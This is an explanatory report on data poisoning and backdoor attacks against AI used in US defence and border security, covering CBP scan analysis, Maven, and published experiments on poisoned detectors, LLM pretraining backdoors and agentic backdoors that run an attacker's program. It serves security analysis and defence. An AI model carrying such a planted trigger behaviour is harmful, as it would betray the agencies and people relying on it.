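# Data Poisoning and the Security of AI Systems in Defence and Homeland Security

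## Where do defence and homeland security agencies use AI, and where does its data come from?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into the system itself. Defence and homeland security agencies now use AI to find vehicles and weapons in satellite images, to check people and cargo at borders and to advise commanders. Much of the data for these systems comes from contractors, commercial suppliers and the open web, so data poisoning has become a practical concern for these agencies. Following one system's data from start to finish makes it easier to see where an attacker could tamper with it.

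### One scan at the border

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border inspection agency within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), X-rays vehicles at land crossings to look for drugs, other contraband and hidden people. In fiscal year 2024, 98.4 million passenger vehicles and 13.0 million commercial vehicles came through these crossings, according to *Land Port Inspections* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that CBP scanned 8 per cent of the passenger vehicles and 27 per cent of the commercial ones. Officers therefore have to look at images of roughly eleven million vehicles a year.

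CBP would like software to check X-ray images before people do. DHS's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023) describes the algorithm CBP wanted from contractors, which would mark anything odd in an image. The document lists requirements and doesn't show what anyone later built. CBP was still asking industry for such tools in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*. However, the 2023 document gives an unusually complete account of where the data goes.

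CBP compiles images from the scanners in its own cloud environment and supplies them to the contractor. FedScoop reported that the agency at one point planned to make around one million images of trucks and cars available to companies. Images are of limited use for training until someone adds a label giving the right answer, such as "empty trailer" or a box around a hidden package. Contractors can do this labelling, and CBP requires them to return any data they have labelled when the contract ends.

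The next step is to train the model, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The training program feeds in an image, compares the model's output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The program can't check the label against what was actually in the truck, so it adjusts the weights to fit a wrong label just as readily as a correct one.

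Developers check a trained model with a held-out test, which scores it on labelled images that were not used in training. CBP wants the results as counts of vehicles correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed and wrongly passed. These counts are good evidence of how the model performs on images like those in the test, but weak evidence of how it performs on other kinds.

When the software goes into service, CBP wants contractors to sign it digitally and keep its source code in CBP's own environment, and it forbids the model from calling other services over the internet. The model's weights stay fixed until the next round of training, even as the scanner processes new trucks. For each live image, the software produces a file of boxes around suspected anomalies. An officer looks at the image and decides whether to send the vehicle for a closer search with dogs, with a videoscope or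 by hand. In 2023 CBP stated a more ambitious goal of "autonomous image analysis for low-risk trade and travel", which might mean that officers never see some images. By the April 2026 request, CBP was describing the tools as support for officers, who stay in the loop.

A search also reveals what the vehicle was carrying, which can serve as a new label. CBP asked for retraining to cope with data drift, a change, not caused by an attacker, between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives (because of new truck designs or cargoes, for example). It also wanted a system that keeps learning as adversaries adapt. Data from a smuggler's truck could therefore be a live input first and a training example later.

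The decision pipeline is the route from the scanner, through the model, to the officer who opens the trailer. Other government systems have similar stages, but different people hold the data at each one.

### Maven and the labelling of imagery

Officials told GAO that the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). Such totals depend on what one counts. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of more than 685 AI-related projects connected with weapons systems.

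Maven, the department's best-known project, began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery. Its core is computer vision, software that finds and classifies objects in pictures and video. It can identify a vehicle or a building and direct an analyst to unusual activity in near real time.

For most of the past few years, Maven belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which gathers and analyses satellite and airborne imagery. The NGA (2024) wrote that Maven's vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling", and it offered a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, its largest labelling effort to date. In September 2025 the contract went to Enabled Intelligence, a young Virginia company (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). Another private firm, Scale AI, had previously held a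 one-year contract to label data for Maven (NGA, *Contract Announcements*).

The government collects much of the imagery, commercial suppliers provide some of it, and contractors label what it shows. Enabled Intelligence's partners include BAE Systems and Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Vantor, then called Maxar Intelligence, also won an NGA contract of about $359 million to give users web access to commercial imagery, so one company is involved in both supplying images and the labelling programme. Such contracting is ordinary, but it means that people outside government make many of the small judgements, such as whether an object is a fuel truck or a missile launcher, that are then treated as correct in training.

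The algorithms also come from many developers. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system and counted at least 21 private companies involved, though interviewees put the number as high as 70. Developers and soldiers tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles. During one stretch, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. This decline was drift, with no enemy involved, so anyone looking for poisoned data has to consider that models also get worse for innocent reasons.

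### Decision support for commanders

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System around the vision algorithms. It is a decision support system, which gathers data and offers assessments or options to a human decision-maker. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such systems take in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, as well as social media, other material from the internet and feeds bought from commercial suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Palantir's public demonstrations show more than 150 sources. The system combines them on one screen, proposes targets, and sends a request up the chain of command. Once a human approves, it sends the target information and the order to fire to an artillery unit.

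Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The evidence comes from interviews and military exercises, so the comparison may overstate the software's benefit. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to check where a report came from.

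The NGA's director put the number of active Maven users at 20,000 in 2025. By September 2026 it was above 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A month later the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In March the deputy secretary had ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding, and that oversight pass from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story, also noted that the software uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

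No single body controls the system's data. The armed services own their unit reports and many of the sensors, and commercial suppliers own the feeds they sell. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025, two years after NATO members joined an exercise on it. Public descriptions mostly concern American information sent to allies, but where a shared picture also includes an ally's reports, that ally controls part of the data.

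Anyone can post on the open web. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted messages and satellite images with posts from civilians who have seen military vehicles nearby, and ranks possible targets. False posts or spoofed sensor readings could mislead such a system even if its training data were perfect.

### Screening travellers and cargo

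DHS listed 238 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, including 83 at CBP and 51 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which handles arrests and deportations inside the country. Law enforcement was the largest category, with 86 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department revised the list in July 2026, and more than 50 entries now count as "high-impact", meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

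One entry in the DHS AI inventory concerns the Consular Consolidated Database, which officers search when screening visa applications and which uses facial recognition to detect fraud. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS removed the database from the high-impact group in July on the ground that its output is not the principal basis for any decision. DHS added a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, which guards airports, to that group. Another entry, Mobile Fortify, is a phone app that border and immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with agency records. FedScoop dates its first use to May 2025.

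The inventory is a rough guide. DHS's inspector general found in 2025 that the department had at first left out 66 uses, and the July revision changed the status of several tools without explanation. It is still clear enough that the agencies keep the records against which the software makes its comparisons. The live input starts with the people under inspection, some of whom have reason to want the system to fail. A traveller presents a face, for example, and a driver decides how to load a truck.

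### Language models for staff

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's central portal for general AI tools. It offers Google's Gemini and, more recently, models from OpenAI and xAI, according to *Cameron Stanley* (2026), ExecutiveGov's article on the department's chief digital and AI officer. Staff can use such models to draft, summarise and search, and the department is moving its search tool for policy documents onto the portal. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million government workers were using AI each month, up from about 80,000 six months earlier. Military Times, which reported the figure, did not break it down by product, so GenAI.mil's share is unclear.

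These are foundation models, which a company trains on a vast and varied body of data and customers then adapt to many purposes. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights produced by the first round. The supplier controls the original training data, much of which comes from the open web, and has already trained the model on it before the customer receives it. A government department can therefore control its own documents and fine-tuning examples, but not the data the supplier used.

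### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security engineers usually aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three terms appear in CBP's requirements. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data or the system, so a leaked archive of border scans would be a failure of confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody alters either without permission, and a false label on a scan would violate it. Availability means that both work when someone needs them, and failures of this kind are routine. Benedict told Congress that CBP wants each large scanner ready for use at least 95 per cent of the time and that the average in fiscal year 2024 was 90 per cent.

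Poisoning is an attack on integrity that alters the data a model learns from. Evasion alters an input to a trained model to make it err, without changing the training data. Model theft copies a model's weights, which breaches confidentiality but does not change how the original behaves.

The attacker considered throughout this report is fairly weak, able to influence some of the data but not to read or change the model's weights or edit the code. This could be a dishonest worker at a labelling subcontractor, a supplier of a commercial feed, or someone who publishes web pages in the hope that an AI company will collect them. A labeller may handle thousands of records, while a visa applicant supplies only one. CBP's contract terms exclude some potential attackers by allowing only US citizens to work with its scan data and requiring the data to stay in the country, but these restrictions don't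 apply to the drivers whose vehicles are scanned.

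## How does corrupted training data change what a model does?

An attacker who can't edit a model's weights directly can still change them by altering the training data used to compute them. How much the weights change, and whether anyone notices, depends on which records the attacker alters and how. Two models small enough to work out by hand illustrate most of these effects.

### Training as a minimisation

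Training on labelled examples is a search for the weights that make the model's average error on those examples as small as possible. In symbols,

$$\theta^{*}(D)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

$D$ is the training data, which holds $n$ records. Record $i$ pairs an input $x_i$, such as an X-ray image, with a label $y_i$, such as "empty trailer". The symbol $\theta$ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for $x_i$ with those weights. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the label, with a larger number for a worse error, and the sum and the $1/n$ average it over all the records. "Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes this average smallest. That value, $\theta^{*}(D)$, gives the weights of the finished model, although real training programs only get close to it.

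The formula has no term for what was really in the trailer, so a false label counts as much as a true one.

An attacker who adds false records therefore faces a problem on two levels, with the ordinary training problem inside their own:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ A\big(\theta^{*}(D\cup P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}(D\cup P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)$$

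$P$ is a set of $k$ false records, and $D\cup P$ is the genuine and false records together. $\mathcal{P}$ contains every set that the attacker could get into the data, given limits on how many records they control and whether they can choose the labels. $A$ is the attacker's score for the finished model, such as the error rate on all vehicles or the chance that one particular launcher is classified as a truck. The part after "subject to" is normal training, which the victim carries out in good faith. The attacker looks for the $P$ that makes this training produce weights with a high $A$.

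This problem is hard to solve exactly because testing each candidate $P$ requires retraining the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the calculation may require full knowledge of the model and its training data (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker without that knowledge can solve the problem for a substitute model and hope that the same records work on the real one. An attacker can also supply wrong labels without solving the problem at all, which someone at a labelling subcontractor is more likely to do.

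### A threshold that moves

Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles by a single measurement, $x$, taken from an image. The training data contains 100 civilian vehicles, whose $x$ averages 2, and 100 missile launchers, whose $x$ averages 6. The model has two weights, one for each class. The loss for a record is the squared distance between its $x$ and the weight for its class. The mean minimizes the average squared distance, so training sets the weights to 2 and 6. The model assigns a new vehicle to the class with the nearer weight, which puts the threshold midway, at 4. It correctly flags a launcher whose $x$ is 4.5.

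An attacker now slips in 25 records with $x=10$ and the label "civilian". The civilian mean and the threshold become

$$\frac{100\times 2+25\times 10}{125}=3.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3.6+6}{2}=4.8$$

The launcher at 4.5 now passes as a civilian vehicle, although the attacker never touched its image, the launcher records or the code.

This attack does leave some evidence. If $x$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, the original model misses 2.3 per cent of launchers and the poisoned one misses 11.5 per cent. On a clean test with equal numbers of each class, overall accuracy falls only from 97.7 to 94.1 per cent, because the higher threshold also causes fewer false alarms on civilian vehicles. A team that monitored only overall accuracy might well attribute the drop to drift.

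The choice of false records matters as well as their number. To move the threshold the same distance, the attacker would need 67 records at $x=6$, where the real launchers are, but only 12 at $x=18$. Those 12 would be much easier to detect, since no genuine vehicle is near 18.

### A backdoor in one weight

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. To see how one can exist without lowering accuracy, give the classifier a second measurement, $t$, which is 1 if a vehicle has a particular painted pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The model calculates

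$$s=x-4-5t$$

and reports "launcher" when the score $s$ is above 0. No vehicle in the clean data has the pattern, so $t$ is always 0 there and the last term vanishes. What remains is the old threshold of 4, and the model gives the same answer as before on every clean record. A launcher at $x=6$ scores 2 without the pattern, and the model flags it. With the pattern it scores −3 and passes. The paint would hide any launcher with an $x$ of up to 9, while a test set without the pattern could not reveal the problem.

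The weight of −5 can come from ordinary training. Because $t$ is 0 in every clean record, its weight has no effect on the error for those records. Only the attacker's records, which are launchers with the pattern and the label "civilian", affect the weight. A launcher at $x=6$ with the pattern scores below zero only if the weight is lower than −2, and training can lower it that far without adding any mistakes on the clean records. In the first example, the 25 false records had to shift an average that 100 genuine records also determined, whereas here no genuine record affects the weight.

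A neural network has millions of weights, and ordinary images don't determine the values of all of them. No single weight is reserved for a painted pattern, but poisoned images can teach the network to respond to one by changing many weights at once.

### Types of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning partly by what the attacker wants. They use the term availability poisoning for attacks that make a model worse across the board, since a model that errs often enough is as useless as one that is switched off. (The attacker still tampers with data, so such an attack begins as a breach of integrity.)

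The oldest cases in the taxonomy are availability attacks. In 2006 researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008 other researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. A 2012 attack on support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, used the two-level problem directly to search for the records that would raise the classifier's loss the most. Label flipping, in which the attacker only swaps labels, is much simpler but may require corrupting a large share of the data. Availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures, as the moved threshold did.

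Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding several records that resemble the target but have the wrong label. An attacker can also target a whole group, such as every vehicle of one make, but the number of false records needed grows with the size of the group.

Backdoor poisoning came later, and Vassilev and colleagues identify BadNets, published by Gu and colleagues in 2017, as the first example. Gu's team added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition, which are more like something a traveller could wear to a checkpoint. However, a backdoor attacker has to get records into the training data and then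 get the trigger in front of the sensor.

In clean-label poisoning, every altered record still carries a label that a human checker would accept. The attacker may want any of the results above, but cannot choose the labels. This limit is realistic where, for example, attackers submit files to a malware-sharing service and antivirus programs label them. Correctly labelled records can still do harm because a network first converts an image into a list of numbers and then uses those numbers to classify it. One method makes small changes to the pixels of, for example, a photograph of a civilian truck until its numbers nearly match those of a particular launcher. A person still sees a truck and approves the label, but training on the photograph makes the network classify images with similar numbers as civilian, including the image of the launcher. The 25 false records in the first example could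 have been of this kind, if the pictures really showed civilian vehicles and the attacker had altered them so that $x$ came out as 10. Backdoors can also be clean-label, although they typically need more poisoned records than backdoors with false labels.

In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise the NIST categories for overlapping and group five of the NIST entries under one heading, data poisoning. A single heading is simpler for an administrator guarding a store of images, who has to stop unauthorised changes whatever their purpose. The attacker's aim matters more to those who test the finished model, because a general loss of accuracy and a backdoor leave very different evidence.

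Some attacks don't fit these categories well. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) studied models that generate images and changed how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. For example, a set of 400 training images might include 200 with a tank and 200 with snow, with 100 images for each of the four combinations. An attacker could replace 50 images of tanks without snow and 50 of snow without tanks with 50 images that show both and 50 that show neither. There would still be 200 tanks and 200 snowy scenes, so counting either would not reveal the change, but three quarters of the snowy images would now contain a tank, up from half. In experiments on pictures of faces and food, Mohus and colleagues shifted such associations with no apparent loss of image quality. An agency that used generated images to train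 other models could pass the false association on to them.

### From classifying images to detecting objects

Most of this research concerns classifiers that assign one label to each image. Maven's vision software and the border scanners need object detectors, which draw a box around each object, name its class and attach a confidence score. An attacker can corrupt the box, the class or the score.

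In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested four backdoors on two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. They added a small chessboard pattern to some of the training images and edited the labels to produce the effect they wanted. To make the detector miss people, for instance, they placed the pattern on each person and deleted that person's box from the label. They trained on public collections of everyday photographs, with "person" as the target class. The attack success rate in the table is the share of attempts in which the detector gave the output the attacker wanted.

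| Effect of the trigger | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate | Success rate after fine-tuning on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false "person" appears at the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| An object with the trigger on it becomes a "person" | 30% | 59–88% | about 18% |
| One trigger turns every object in the image into a "person" | 30% | 47–76% | about 14% |
| A person with the trigger on them disappears | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

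The poisoned detectors lost less than 10 per cent of their performance on clean images. Chan and colleagues also checked that the pattern wasn't merely covering people up. The same pattern hid fewer than 5 per cent of people from detectors with no backdoor.

The last column matters to any agency that downloads a public model and fine-tunes it on its own images. Fine-tuning on clean data mostly removed the backdoors that changed an object's class, but those that made the detector report false people or miss real ones still largely worked. Chan and colleagues suggest that creating a false person depends only on the detector having memorised the pattern, whereas changing a class also depends on what the object looks like, and the two collections define some classes differently. For example, only one includes computer monitors under "TV".

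Researchers have studied attacks on object detectors much less than attacks on classifiers. *BadDet+* (2026) found only a few published attacks on detectors and even fewer effective defences, but the attacks have become more varied. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) claims to present the first detector backdoor with a trigger that people can't see. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points to attacks in which one backdoor changes objects' classes, hides objects and adds false ones across a whole scene.

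### Poisoned images of military vehicles

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested whether results like these also hold for military imagery. Because so little military data is public, the team, from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, had to build its own dataset of 1,456 images from online sources. The images contain 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

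They chose the BadDet attack in which one trigger changes the class of every object in the image, here to "military truck". They blended a small, colourful square into the top left corner of the training images as the trigger, testing nine sizes from 10 to 50 pixels across. They fine-tuned two ready-made detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned collection. They measured ordinary performance on clean images with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, up to a maximum of 100. To measure the attack success rate, they put the trigger into every test image. The ranges in the table cover all nine trigger sizes.

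| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

This attack is a poor backdoor. It worked best with 40 per cent of the images poisoned and the largest trigger, succeeding 52.2 per cent of the time against YOLOv3. But this also cut the F1 score on clean images from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that anyone running a normal test would have noticed. With 20 per cent poisoned, performance fell only slightly, but the attack hardly worked.

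Even the successful attacks may have had little to do with the trigger. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors also mistook objects in clean images for military trucks, often at a rate at least as high as the attack success rate. They suspect that the many wrong labels taught the detectors to confuse the classes in general. If so, the experiment resembles the moved threshold more than the hidden weight, and the success rates overstate how well the trigger worked.

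In the BadDet experiments, the same attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time on one public collection and 75.7 per cent on the other, with 30 per cent of images poisoned and a trigger of 49 pixels. It isn't clear why the attack did so much worse on military vehicles. The TNO collection is far smaller, and the team also used a different trigger and blended it in more strongly, so the subject of the pictures may not be the cause.

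Liezenga and colleagues chose a visible patch because they think it is the most plausible trigger in the field. An enemy is unlikely to get inside a well-guarded military camera system and add invisible noise to its images, but could fix a printed patch to a tank or a building. They also assume that nobody inspects every picture in a large open collection, and they say military developers increasingly depend on such collections for training data. However, the attacker would have to find a combination of trigger size and poisoned share that works. The results show no clear pattern to guide that choice, so the attacker would need trial and error on a model like the victim's. Mislabelling a fifth or more of the data would also risk discovery, either by someone looking through the images or in a test on correctly labelled ones. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on object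 detectors are still underdeveloped. They would worry more if researchers transferred clean-label attacks from classifiers to detectors, because clean-label attacks need fewer poisoned images and are harder to see.

This reading is sensible, but the experiment was limited. Most of the pictures show vehicles from the ground, while many military systems use images taken from the air. The team added the triggers digitally, so they didn't measure how well a printed patch would work on a real vehicle in rain or at an angle. They also didn't test whether a trigger could make the model mistake a tank for a civilian car, which is probably the error an attacker would want most.

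### Finding the patches with AutoDetect

The same team built a detector for poisoned images, also called AutoDetect. It is a data-level defence, which means it checks the data before training and doesn't need access to the model. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on a large public collection of everyday photographs. It rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but does worse on an artificial patch, because such patterns are rare in photographs.

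AutoDetect compares the original image with the rebuilt one and averages the error over a 25-by-25-pixel square, which it slides across the image one pixel at a time. It first does this with a small set of images the defender trusts (99 for the military vehicles) to measure how much error is normal. It then flags any image whose worst square falls in the top few per cent of the normal range. The defender chooses the exact cut-off.

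The team measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With patches of 25 by 25 pixels, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles and 0.965 and 0.970 on two public collections. PAD, an existing tool for locating patches, scored 0.902 on the military vehicles but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the public collections. Several methods from factory inspection, where software looks for defects in near-identical products, did little or no better than chance on the varied photographs.

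The score depends heavily on the size of the patch. On the larger public collection, it fell to 0.802 for patches of 20 pixels, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10 pixels, which is no better than guessing. Shrinking the sliding square to match raised the score to 0.831 for the 15-pixel patches, but only to 0.632 for the 10-pixel ones. A patch showing a banana with a white border was also harder to find than one showing a high-contrast chessboard.

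Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to be worth finding. But in their own attacks, with 30 per cent of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 and the 15-pixel patch had the highest against YOLOv3. The wrong labels may have caused both results rather than the patches, but in that case AutoDetect, which checks images and not labels, would be looking for the less harmful part of the attack. Removing the flagged images, retraining the model and testing whether the attack still succeeds would help to settle this, but the team left that experiment for later work.

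## How much data must an attacker control, and how could it get in?

In TNO's experiments on military vehicles, even a weak attack required wrong labels on about a third of the training images. Attacks that need such a large share are harder to carry out on big collections, because the attacker must supply more false data. But experiments on language models suggest that size doesn't protect a collection from every attack. For some backdoors, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough at every size of collection tested.

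### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment of this kind. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). They studied pretraining, the first and longest round of a language model's training, by building models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

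The team trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The team also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

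Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally. To test this, the team gave the models 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

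With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

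About one token in 619,000 of the largest model's training data was poisoned. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. Clean data may also fail to remove a backdoor, as in the earlier classifier, where no number of clean vehicle examples would have corrected the one weight that held it.

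### The same test in fine-tuning

The gibberish attack is crude, so the team tried a second one on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and used poisoned examples to train it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

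Fine-tuning matters more to most government departments, since they rarely pretrain models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records.

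For the Llama runs, the team fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records in the set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so an attacker needs roughly four more records when the set is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

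Some training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the team raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 per cent fell from 90 to 20.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoor it tested made models produce gibberish. One that hid a particular unit's movements from an analyst would be much worse, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. The largest model tested, with 13 billion weights, was also much smaller than the leading commercial models.

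Companies also train a model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that such training could remove their language-switching backdoor. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the team knew what the backdoor did and chose examples to counter it, whereas a defender usually wouldn't know what the backdoor did.

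A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

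The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, ordinary text that might already be on the victim's machine. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the attacker's command, so the success rate for a single try would be lower.

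| Model size (weights) | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Poisoned documents written as ordinary technical prose generally worked better than imitation conversations, so a filter that looks for fake conversations could miss the more effective documents.

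These results partly answer the question about later training, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to cause dangerous behaviour. Hu's team used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly's. Hu's team also tried a rate of 0.0005 per cent, which is 500,000 tokens and close to the amount in the 250 documents. At that rate, the largest model still sometimes produced the command. That could be enough against an agent that handles thousands of requests, but it is a weaker result than the one in the table.

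Larger models don't always retain more of the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers inserted text into public discussions to make models favour one answer over another without a trigger. Models with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect after instruction training, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the lack of a trigger in this one is a plausible reason their results conflict. Ordinary training examples can contradict a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

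### The advice to outnumber the poison

The official advice assumes that clean data dilutes poison. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and cyber security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Among many other measures, the agencies recommend adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. They add that the poisoned samples must be few for this to work. The guide came out five months before the 250-document study.

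The advice works for the moved threshold in the earlier example, where false and genuine records are averaged together. With 1,000 civilian vehicles instead of 100, the 25 false records would raise the threshold to only about 4.1, rather than 4.8, and the launcher at 4.5 would no longer pass.

For backdoors, however, Souly's results are strong evidence against relying on dilution with clean data. In the fine-tuning runs, a hundred times more clean data would have given almost no extra protection.

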